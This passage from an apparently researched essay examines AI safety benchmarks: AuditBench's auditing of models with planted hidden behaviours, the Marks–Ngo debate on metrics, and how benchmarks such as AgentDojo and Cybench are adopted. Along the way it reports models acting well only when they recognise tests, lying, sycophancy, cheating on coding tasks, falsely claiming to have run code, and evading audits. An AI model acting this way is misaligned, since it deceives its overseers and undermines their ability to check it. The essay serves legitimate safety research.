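AuditBench's results partly support Roger. The basic agent rarely noticed the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, and none of the internal tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the model began writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Since there are only 14 behaviours, a tool that turned complete failure into complete success on one would add about seven points to the average. Three such changes would account for nearly all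 the improvement from 35.5% to 58.0%. However, the sparse autoencoder's eight successes in 16 show that intermediate results also occur, which a single pass-or-fail score would have hidden.

Greenblatt's main concern was that the test models would be too unlike the systems he feared most. Current models are bad at hiding information, so auditors can learn a lot by provoking them. He doesn't expect this to work on the most dangerous systems. If he is right, researchers who try to raise the score could spend years perfecting methods that will fail on those systems. The three best tools on AuditBench all work by prompting, so they may share this weakness. Another comment on the post argued that even an auditor who found the planted problem every time would have little assurance about a new model, because an advanced system might deliberately exploit any remaining blind spots.

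Marks had already written that test models need to represent the misaligned systems people might meet, especially those that are hard to audit. This accepts Greenblatt's point but doesn't solve the problem, because no one has a sample of such systems to copy. AuditBench partly addresses it by varying how its models were trained, and advises researchers not to trust a tool that has worked only on models trained in one way.

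Greenblatt also said that good test models had been very hard to make. Marks confirmed this and estimated that the first one took 8 to 12 person-months. About 30% of that time probably went into developing and checking the method of training on invented documents, and he guessed that another model of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 person-months. At that rate, 56 models would take 84 to 168 person-months. AuditBench avoided that much work by having language models write most of the training material.

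Automation made it easier to repeat a mistake. After the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that some models continued past the end of their own reply and wrote the user's next message. In one part of the training data, an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The basic agent's success rate fell from about 37% in the original announcement to 35.5%, and the scaffolded tools still performed best.

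A test model is also of little use if it barely shows its planted behaviour, because an agent that finds nothing may not be at fault. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues used seven of AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B, and chose them by how clearly they showed their behaviour.

### Faults that nobody planted

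Marks himself worried that researchers would develop methods that work only on planted faults, or much better on them than on natural ones. He said it would eventually be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from test models. Training a model intensively on one odd behaviour may leave traces that a naturally occurring fault would not, and a tool could succeed by detecting those traces.

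There is now some direct evidence for this. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as bringing up submarines in any discussion of military matters. (Test models of this kind are usually called "model organisms".) They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers mixed it into an ordinary stage of training, as might happen by accident. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the effect could differ in larger models or with more serious faults.

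Test models can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace point out that researchers have usually checked whether a model shows the planted behaviour but not whether training has damaged it in other ways. Using 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, they found that a simple method of reading a model's internal activity revealed more in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. The relationship was less consistent in 163 models they had trained to make biased medical decisions. Among those with a racial bias, an interpretability tool revealed more about the bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge. Among those with a gender bias, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. Researchers therefore can't correct for the damage by adding a fixed number of points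 to a tool's score.

An alternative is to test auditing methods on faults that developed naturally. Kane and colleagues did this with a method that briefly trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has a hidden tendency should learn the behaviour more easily. The openly available model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters brought this behaviour to 64% of the level reached by training all of them. Two behaviours that the model was not known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero.

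The method seems to work on both planted and natural faults, which is what Marks wanted to see. But an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and AuditBench's agent often failed to suspect the right one. Kane and colleagues also relied on an earlier search for prompts that make the model misbehave. That search had found no prompts that produced the two comparison behaviours, but this doesn't prove that none exist.

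Marks suggested testing agents on models that companies have already released, with the faults found after release as the answer key. An agent could try to discover Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tasks, or the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw one version of GPT-4o. These tests would be more realistic than any test with a planted fault. But the answer key would contain only faults that someone had noticed, so an agent could miss a better-hidden fault and still get a perfect score.

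## The case for understanding before metrics

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objects to treating auditing as a science of rising scores, and better test models would not answer his objection. He commented on Marks's post that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. He thinks the alignment problem is serious because machine-learning researchers have chased scores instead of developing deep explanations of how artificial minds work. He also thinks that copying the fields Marks admired would steer people away from such explanations, the one thing alignment researchers ought to contribute.

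*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly argues that most people working in AI have given up the ambition to understand minds. It attributes this to the bitter lesson, since the fastest way to build more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work.

### Theories that change the questions

Ngo's argument relies on the distinction between normal and revolutionary science that the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn drew in 1962. In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, roughly a set of assumptions, methods and model solutions, and work on puzzles they expect to solve with it. In a revolution, they replace some of those assumptions and change their idea of what needs explaining. They may lose an explanation they thought they had, because the new theory has no place for it. Benchmarks suit normal science, where everyone agrees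 what a better answer would look like, but they are much less useful for comparing two theories whose supporters disagree about what needs explaining.

Suppose physicists after Galileo had adopted a benchmark for how accurately they could predict the motion of balls rolling down ramps. They could have raised their scores for decades with smoother ramps and better clocks. But the benchmark would have given them no reason to ask, as Newton eventually did, whether the force that pulls a ball downhill also keeps the Moon in its orbit. Ngo argues more generally that physicists in Galileo's time had no idea which numbers would matter, so turning physics into a contest over scores would have lost most of the progress that followed. He adds that predicting which open problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory.

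These examples are stronger evidence against relying on scores alone than against using scores at all. Astronomers spent decades improving their predictions of Mercury's orbit, which was close to hill-climbing, and the small error they couldn't remove became early evidence for general relativity.

### The exchange with Marks

Marks replied that scientific understanding is compatible with measurement, because researchers who claim an insight can show that it is real by solving a problem nobody else can. Atomic physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Kuhn himself offers some support for this view. He wrote that paradigms win acceptance by outperforming their competitors on a few problems that practitioners consider acute.

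Interpretability researchers have good reason to want such a check. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, and they often pick out something sensible, such as a bird's eye and beak. In 2018, researchers found that some of these maps looked just as convincing when they came from an untrained network with random weights. The check isn't foolproof either, as Marks found. He and his colleagues had used interpretability to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. He later learned that deleting the gendered words worked about as well.

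Marks accepted that researchers may not know which problem an insight will solve until they have had the insight. He was happy for them to construct a suitable problem afterwards, but preferred problems that people can specify in advance, because these can guide a field. A change of paradigm could make the chosen problems irrelevant, but that risk applies to any concrete problem, with or without a score, so the argument from Kuhn gave no particular reason to reject scores. If Ngo thought that finding planted faults was the wrong problem, Marks wanted to hear why.

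Ngo answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand what it should solve. He argued that researchers should keep track of unresolved problems without trying to predict which ones a new theory will settle. Much of his case depends on the claim that bad metrics are worse than no metrics because they confuse and mislead people. He expects any proxy for alignment designed now to be bad.

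Ngo then defended most of the conditions that Marks had complained about. He argued that newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and that people should disagree about which lines of research are promising, because nobody knows. He also thought that a field whose ideas are changing quickly will be hard to join, and that the easiest way to help outsiders catch up is to stop making rapid progress. He imagined someone telling Einstein that his thought experiments about riding on light beams were too hard to quantify, and that he should pick a metric for theories and optimise that instead.

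Ngo also rejected the idea that researchers depend on their peers' reactions to learn whether a project went well. He thinks they get feedback from reality, and that science works because they can trust it over their colleagues' opinions. This is an odd point to use against Marks, whose metric also lets researchers get feedback without asking a senior colleague, since an agent either finds the planted fault or doesn't. People's opinions still influence which faults they plant.

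In his second reply, Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and admitted to sending other researchers irritable messages about badly chosen problems. He said he was proposing a single metric, after a good deal of technical work on auditing, and wasn't encouraging everyone to invent their own, which he expected would go badly. He also argued that although confusion may be normal in a young field, a discovery that made it easier to tell which research was succeeding would still be good.

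By this point Ngo and Marks agreed on more than Ngo's opening comment suggested. They still differed on whether anyone understands alignment well enough to design a good metric for part of it. Marks thinks he might, at least for auditing. He had asked Ngo for specific reasons to doubt it, but Ngo had given only general ones. The AuditBench results and Greenblatt's doubts about the test models bear on the question more directly than the history of physics does.

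### Science or engineering

Other commenters thought Ngo had the wrong kind of field in mind. Physicists want to explain the world and may disagree about what counts as an explanation, whereas alignment researchers want to build a powerful AI system that does no terrible harm, and they agree much more about this aim than about how to achieve it. One commenter described the work as engineering that happens to need some science, and pointed out that engineers can get well ahead of theory.

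The same commenter argued that Ngo's dislike of authority is a reason to want good metrics. In most sciences, checking a theory is much easier than inventing one, so newcomers don't have to trust eminent colleagues. If only a few people can tell whether a piece of alignment research is right, everyone else has to trust them, unless a good metric lets others check it. The commenter also thought that the number of researchers matters even in theoretical physics, where others would eventually have discovered general relativity without Einstein.

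Ngo had already agreed that some people should do engineering, for example to improve cybersecurity, but he doubted they would make much progress without a firm scientific foundation. Deep learning is a difficult case for his view, because its engineers made a great deal of progress without one. He could fairly reply that their progress was in capability, and that this is how the alignment problem arose.

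### Failures that trial and error can't correct

Dangerous AI may also differ from other engineering problems in ways that support Ngo. One is that a powerful system might exploit whatever a test misses, as in the earlier objection to auditing. An image classifier doesn't look for gaps in its benchmark, so engineers can find and repair them one at a time. Auditors who search for hidden goals among the labelled features of a model's internal activity could find every planted fault and still miss the real ones, if dangerous thoughts don't take the form of such features.

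Anthropic ran into a mild version of this problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Researchers then weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. As Ngo would expect, they needed some understanding of the model to discover that the score was misleading. But they didn't need a complete theory of artificial minds, and they still used the score to measure the difference.

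The second argument is that hill-climbing depends on trial and error, and where trial and error works for AI, companies will do much of it anyway, because customers complain about visible faults and engineers fix them. Some alignment researchers therefore think that people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails. The most familiar case is a system whose capabilities grow so suddenly that its designers have to get it right the first time, but trial and error can also fail in less dramatic ways.

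Trying to improve a metric can hide a problem instead of fixing it. An executive who pays software developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard may get fewer errors, or may get a program that fails silently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it toward the highly rated ones, carries a similar risk because it also rewards answers whose faults the raters overlook. In other cases nobody thinks to ask the right question. An AI system might design a cheap fusion generator that passes every test, and its users might learn only later how easily someone can turn it into a bomb. Harm can also be too slow for a test to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory trial could have revealed what decades of exposure would do to people.

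This argument divides the possibilities too neatly into cases where trial and error works and cases where it doesn't. Alignment may be too hard for ordinary commercial fixes but still easy enough that extra attempts, made early, would help. The value of a safety benchmark depends partly on how likely that middle case is, which nobody knows. Researchers can also sometimes turn a failure they can't observe into one they can, which is why they plant faults in test models. Even the argument's supporters value interpretability because it might expose hidden problems that researchers could then work on by trial and error.

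### Ideas that couldn't have won on a benchmark

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) consider what a whole field loses when it judges research mainly by benchmarks. One of them is Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, so the criticism comes at least partly from within the mainstream.

Some proponents of this view borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Some bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Ideas can have similar histories. Riemann developed his geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and Einstein needed it for general relativity about sixty years later. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis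 on rounding errors that didn't mention neural networks. Nobody could have set a benchmark for these uses in advance.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax". Work that can't yet compete on the current metric struggles to attract researchers, money and publications, and may disappear before anyone finds a use for it. A new approach has to compete with methods that researchers have spent years tuning for the same test. In the late 1990s, neural networks lost ground to support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the time. Neural networks survived because a few researchers kept working on them.

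They expect the tax to be higher for safety. Researchers can often test whether a machine behaves intelligently by checking its answers against facts, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. Whether a system is aligned or interpretable depends on standards that people have to work out together and have not agreed on. Some proposed standards of fairness are mathematically incompatible with each other. Decades of experience gave researchers some confidence that capability scores followed real progress, but there is no such record for safety scores. If researchers compete on safety scores now, they may make rapid progress toward whichever definition happened to become popular first.

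This distinction applies better to fairness than to extinction. Nobody needs to deliberate about whether human extinction would be a failure, and agreeing on values wouldn't make that failure easier to test for.

The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because all the examples are ideas that survived. Neural networks returned to favour after they succeeded on a benchmark, the image collection ImageNet, in 2012. Lotfi and colleagues concede that no one can observe the innovations that were lost, and compare their case to protecting species without knowing which will prove essential. They cite a 2020 analysis which found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing, but accept that computing costs and the influence of industry may have contributed. They also cite a study of 41 million papers, but it concerns what happens when scientists use AI tools, so it has little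 bearing on benchmarks.

Their remedies are more moderate than Ngo's position. Conferences could rank papers under several sets of criteria and accept the best from each, so that an original paper with poor scores could still get in. Funders could support exploratory work for a limited time and later check what it produced. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, and think that if they are wrong about the danger, the result will be "some inefficiency". Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years might find that inefficiency harder to accept, and would not be reassured that Einstein found a use for Riemann's work sixty years later.

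### Judging research without a score

Researchers who distrust the available scores still need some way to tell good work from bad. Ngo first answers that great researchers can judge for themselves, and that everyone else should prioritize learning to do so. His more objective standard is whether a theory makes powerful, novel predictions. He later added that a scientific approach to alignment should be able to reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that if it worked, people would know in advance. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests that researchers ask whether their work is bringing them closer to understanding what is happening. People who are fooling themselves would answer yes, so checking a theory's predictions is more useful.

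Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged progress largely by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a model's internal activity. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew what the remaining error meant for how well they understood the model. The team learned more by testing the prediction that, if the features were meaningful, a classifier built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data. By and large it didn't. Ngo could cite the focus on reconstruction accuracy as an example of able people being misled by a bad metric, and Marks could cite the classifier test as an example of them being corrected by a concrete task.

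The team has since stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now tests its work on specific tasks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the abandoned goal and points to progress in finding circuits, small parts of a network that account for a behaviour. It calls for circuits that are simple and rigorously faithful to what the network does. Researchers can measure both qualities to some extent, so even people who aim for full understanding can make some use of metrics.

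Marks would give a newcomer clearer instructions than Ngo would. Marks would have them give an auditing agent a new tool and see whether it finds more faults, while Ngo would tell them to pursue whichever line of research they believe in, or the one with the best mentor. The newcomer might start with something nobody can fully explain, such as why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other ways. They could spend a useful week writing down what two explanations predict about an untried case and then running the experiment, without needing a benchmark.

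But someone has to decide whether the result matters, and experts don't agree very well on the quality of research. A graduate student who needs publications may therefore choose the problem with a leaderboard, even if Ngo advises otherwise, unless conferences and funders adopt changes like those Lotfi and colleagues propose.

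## Do benchmarks move researchers?

The steering strategy depends on researchers, including students, choosing a safety problem because it has a good benchmark, whatever they believe about extinction. Hendrycks and Woodside expect thousands of researchers to do this. There is plenty of data on which benchmarks researchers use, but much less on what they would have worked on if a particular benchmark had never appeared.

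### What ImageNet changed

ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, is the usual example of a benchmark that moved researchers to a new approach. Its organisers held a yearly contest in which programs had to name the object in each picture. The contest ran from 2010 to 2017, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes this as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, and notes that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference for the new approach the following year. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept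 deep learning, or might still not have accepted it. Neural networks had a poor reputation, and it took a striking result on a test that everyone understood to change people's minds.

Wilson's account is plausible, but it describes a change in methods. Computer vision researchers were trying to recognise objects before 2012, and many of them kept doing so afterwards with different tools. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* summarises work by Koch and Peterson on the same kind of change. Boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines faded quickly after about 2014, partly because benchmarks favoured deep learning, whose scores researchers could reliably raise by building larger models. Hendrycks and Woodside need a bigger change, in which someone who would have spent the year improving a translation system works on detecting hidden goals instead. ImageNet is weak evidence that a benchmark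 can cause such a change.

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt considers why the effort spent on ImageNet wasn't wasted. He accepts nearly all the standard complaints about benchmarks, including that they narrow research and encourage gaming, but points out that they have still driven progress. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. With so much competition on one small public test, the scores could easily have become meaningless.

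A model's accuracy on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, even a similar one, but the rankings of models carry over well. Popular models come in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order holds on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is the same size as ImageNet but as different as possible in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. So researchers who competed on a slightly arbitrary test still learned which design was better.

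Safety researchers would need similar evidence, for example that a training method that scores best on one honesty test also does so on a different test built by someone else. Hardt gives reasons to expect rankings to be less stable than in the ImageNet years. One model may get more practice at the test from its web training data than another, although researchers can correct for this by first giving every model the same practice material. Adding a few weak models to a ranking that combines many tasks can also change the order at the top. An unstable leaderboard might still attract researchers, but it would not reliably show which of their methods worked.

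### Most benchmarks attract few users

ImageNet is also very unusual. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 vision and language benchmarks listed on Papers With Code, a public repository of results. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more dates. The true share is probably lower, because a benchmark that nobody reported a result on would not be in the sample. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and the top 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%.

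In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how unevenly datasets were used within 133 research communities, each working on one task such as face recognition. They used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Here it is the average difference in use between pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. For example, if a community has ten datasets, one used in 16 papers and the others in one paper each, the average difference is 3 and the average use is 2.5, so the coefficient is 3/5 = 0.60. The median for the 133 communities in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for each community's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

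Making a dataset for a problem doesn't ensure that people who work on the problem will use it. In the median research community, 62.5% of the datasets were made for the community's own task, but 57.8% of the papers that used a dataset took one from another task. Borrowing was less common in language research, where the median was 27.4%, and the trend toward concentration on a few datasets was also weaker. This is mildly encouraging, since most recent safety benchmarks test language models.

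Who builds a benchmark also matters. Of the 43,140 dataset uses that Koch and colleagues could trace, more than half involved datasets introduced by twelve institutions. The researchers suspect that popular datasets attract more use because a result on a famous dataset makes a paper more credible, even when a lesser-known one would suit the problem better. Wealthy institutions may also build better datasets, and the counts fit both explanations. Either way, a small safety organisation with a good idea for a benchmark probably has a better chance of getting it adopted if it works with a well-known university.

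Competition for researchers' attention has since increased. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences. The share of benchmark papers rose from 10.07% in 2022 to 18.16% in an incomplete count for 2025, which works out to an increase from about 1,700 papers to about 3,300.

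A field with many benchmarks may fail to settle on any of them. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers about models for data such as satellite images. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, and 35% of the papers used none of the ten most popular ones. Koch and colleagues worry about too much concentration, but advocates of steering should probably worry more about too little, because a score can't direct a field if every group reports a different one.

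A prize doesn't guarantee that researchers will use a dataset either. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) counted how often papers in one area of education research reused the same data. Two datasets that had won a prize from the neighbouring field of educational data mining were each used six times, but another winner only once.

### Who uses the safety benchmarks

Some safety benchmarks have done much better than this. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, presents a framework that others can extend for testing whether attackers can take over an AI agent through the data it reads. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used it to test agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to its parent agency, NIST. The center also extended the benchmark for a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according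 to the AgentDojo page in Inspect Evals, a British government library of ready-made tests.

Elon Musk's company xAI has used AgentDojo in five model cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks (also called system cards). These are *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). AgentDojo's attacks on Grok 4.1 succeeded 5% of the time when the model reasoned before answering and 1% when it didn't.

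Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges, spread in a similar way after Zhang, Perry and colleagues released it in August 2024 (*Cybench*, 2024). Jasper, one of its creators, lists its use in British and American government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The o1 test came out that December. Cybench's popularity also helped it spread further, since TakeOverBench, a website that tracks scores on dangerous abilities, gives its nearly 100 citations as one reason for choosing it over several alternatives.

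Cybench didn't stay useful for long. On the 35 challenges Anthropic could run, Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both had 100%, according to *Cybench*, an online extract from an Anthropic system card. The contents of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) list neither Cybench nor AgentDojo, but they do list CVE-Bench, another winner of the SafeBench contest, and WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. The Grok 4.1 card also included WMDP and reported that the model answered 87% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 61% for human experts.

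The Grok cards are less independent evidence than they seem. Hendrycks advises xAI on safety (Fortune, 2025) and helped create WMDP and MASK, which the company uses. His center gave prizes to AgentDojo, Cybench and BioLP-bench, all of which are in the Grok 4.1 card. xAI might have chosen the same tests without him, but its choices are weak evidence on whether people will adopt a benchmark when they don't know its supporters. Cybench's use by Anthropic and two governments is better evidence.

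The SafeBench prizes probably contributed little to the early uptake, since some seem to have gone to benchmarks that were already succeeding. Invariant Labs announced AgentDojo's award in April 2025, in *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025), and by then the government tests of o1 had already included Cybench.

All of these users are testing models. Research on methods matters more to the steering strategy, and AuditBench, the collection of models with planted faults, offers evidence about that. Sheshadri and colleagues announced AuditBench on 10 March 2026, and by November at least four papers had tried new auditing methods on it.

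- *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned. With AuditBench's own investigator agent, it did better than every other method in the comparison.
- *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper for the ICML conference, tests two ways of comparing a model before and after training. The first isolates the main direction in which training changed the model's weights. It gave large gains on models that had learned their fault from invented documents, but almost none on those trained on conversations. The second looks for words that training made more likely but that the model still rarely produces. It matched the first method's results and also worked without access to the original model.
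- *WaXup* (2026) addresses a problem with training a model to describe hidden behaviours. With only 520 example models to learn from, the standard version soon memorised them. The remedy is to create extra examples by averaging the weights of existing ones.
- Kane and colleagues used AuditBench to check their method of brief retraining on a suspected behaviour.

Another paper, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), reused the training documents for four of AuditBench's behaviours to study how to transfer beliefs from one version of a model to another.

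Four methods papers in about eight months is a good start for a specialised benchmark, and they include the kind of work that Marks hoped for. The methods don't yet compete directly, because each group scored its own differently. *Introspection Adapters* used the standard agent, while *WaXup* put 50 fixed questions to each model and had a language model judge the replies. Kane and colleagues screened 13 models and kept only the seven that showed their behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary copy of the same model. The screening was a sensible precaution, but it means their result can't be compared directly with the others.

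### Thousands of papers on tiny changes

Research on image classifiers shows what can happen when a safety problem does attract many researchers. In 2013, researchers reported that calculated changes to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier mislabel it. The problem was easy to score. Researchers limited the size of the change and measured how many images a classifier still got right under the worst changes they could find.

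By the early 2020s, a running list kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini contained more than 3,000 papers on manipulated inputs of this general kind. RobustBench, the area's main public leaderboard, tracks the best defences. One of its tests uses CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide. Under the standard limit on how much these images can be altered, a well-known method from 2017 classifies about 44% of them correctly, and by 2024 the best entry reached about 75%. Classifiers get more than 99% of unaltered images right, so years of work by a large community closed a little over half of the gap.

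This was real progress on a hard problem, and by Ren and colleagues' standard it was also a good target, since better ordinary accuracy didn't bring more resistance to such changes. But in 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the threat was mostly unrealistic. Papers often justified the work by describing criminals or saboteurs, but few real attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and most would have easier ways to get what they wanted. Defenders could answer that the research addressed a deliberately simple version of a harder problem, and that a field unable to solve the simple version would be unlikely to solve the harder one. That is a fair reason to study the simple version for a while, but a weaker reason for so many papers to keep the same rules, which some probably did for convenience.

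The case supports half of the steering strategy. Researchers will work for years on a well-defined safety score, including many who have no particular interest in extinction. But they may keep using the original definition long after others have questioned its relevance. A surprising discovery seems to have drawn researchers to the subject, and simple rules made it easy for them to stay. The RobustBench leaderboard did not create the interest, because it only appeared in 2020, when many researchers were already working on the subject.

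### Interest can come first

The same doubt applies to almost all the uptake figures. MMLU appeared in 2020, and the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K in 2021, but Xue and colleagues found that the number of papers using them rose sharply only from 2023. The tests hadn't changed, but language models had become much better and far more popular, and researchers needed a way to compare them. Xue and colleagues also found that safety and robustness grew more steeply than any other topics in their data. A safety benchmark released during those years would probably have gained users even if it didn't influence what anyone chose to work on.

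The AuditBench papers may have been written for similar reasons. Researchers were already comparing models before and after training when Marks used that work as an example in his proposal. A new benchmark gave them a better way to test their ideas, which is valuable, but they may have studied the same problem without it. The steering strategy is supposed to bring in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and a count of papers can't distinguish them from safety researchers who have switched benchmarks.

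Developers can also use a benchmark without making progress on the problem it measures. They report Cybench scores to check for danger, and those scores rose to 100% because models became more capable. Even a score that developers want to improve can get worse. xAI reported that it had trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and that this training reduced lying. But on MASK, a benchmark xAI had adopted, the new model lied in 49% of cases with reasoning and 46% without, compared with 43% for Grok 4. The training may well have helped, since Grok 4.1 might have lied even more without it.

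Difference-in-differences could help researchers separate a benchmark's effect from other causes of growth a little better. Suppose a topic with a new benchmark goes from 100 papers a year to 160, while a similar topic without one goes from 100 to 130. If the first topic would also have grown by 30 papers without the benchmark, the benchmark's estimated effect is the other 30. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) used this method to study whole areas of research. It estimated that deep learning raised the number of publications in computer vision by 42% and in language processing by 35%, and that deep learning's impact was 3.1 times that of interpretability.

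The method assumes that the two topics would have grown equally without the benchmark. That is hard to believe, because people prefer to build benchmarks for problems that are about to become popular. The Center for AI Safety advises benchmark builders to wait until a problem becomes feasible.

### A fairer comparison

A funder could largely avoid this difficulty by comparing benchmark proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly lost. If reviewers rated two proposals almost equally, the problems they address should have had about equal prospects. Discarding the weak proposals and choosing among the rest by lottery would be better still.

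The funder would then have to count all papers on each problem, whether or not they used the new benchmark. Counting only papers that report benchmark scores would favor the winning proposals, because the other benchmarks would not exist. To see whether benchmarks attract newcomers, the funder should also record how many authors had never worked on safety before. After a few years, it should ask experts who don't know which proposals won to try the resulting methods on new tests, to see whether the newcomers achieved anything.

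Neither of the Center for AI Safety's competitions could have been used to test whether benchmarks move researchers. Most of SafeBench's losing entries exist as benchmarks too, so comparing them with the winners would measure only the effect of the prize. The 2022 competition never had winners, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

A proper trial would have to be much larger than either. Suppose research on a problem grows noticeably in 20% of cases without a benchmark and in 40% with one. The funder would need about 80 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. Funding one group would cost $2.4 million at Duan's rough estimate of $30,000 per benchmark, which is nearly ten times SafeBench's budget but small for a strategy meant to redirect a third of machine-learning research.

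The trial could still exaggerate the benefit, because some of the researchers who moved to a funded problem might come from an unfunded one in the same trial. The funder would have to look at what newcomers had worked on before. A few benchmarks also get most of the use, so if the strategy works mainly through an occasional success like ImageNet, a group of 80 might not include one. The trial could then find no effect even though the strategy was worth pursuing.

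## What do safety benchmarks measure?

Encouraging researchers to improve a safety score is useful only if the score measures safety. Several groups examined whether existing benchmarks measure safety in 2026. Some classified the benchmarks' methods, and others ran many models on several benchmarks to see whether the results agreed. Most of the benchmarks they studied concern everyday harms rather than extinction. The same weaknesses would matter more in a test of catastrophic risk, because researchers could not wait for a catastrophe before correcting the test.

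### Known dangers, marked pass or fail

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81%) test only for known risks, using triggers that the designers chose in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of a familiar problem. Five examine a well-documented weakness of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, in the context of safety. Only two look for failures that nobody had predicted, one by having language models write the test questions and the other by having several models interact. They found some, such as behaviour that gets worse as models get larger.

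Open-ended searches are rare partly because a benchmark's scoring rule has to specify the right answer, which is hard to do for a failure nobody has imagined. An auditor who explores a model freely has a better chance of finding such a failure, but two auditors will explore different things, so their results are harder to compare. Yu and colleagues recommend that designers at least state which risks their tests leave out, as 72 of the 210 did.

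Most scores also don't reflect how serious a failure is. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only metric is the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those justify the scale they use. Most benchmarks (143, or 68%) test models on single-turn exchanges (one prompt and one reply). In November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. They reveal even less about an agent that could pursue a goal for days.

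Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as trends rather than exact measurements. They also counted every benchmark equally, although a few account for most of the use, so the percentages are a better guide to which benchmarks designers build than to which ones developers run.

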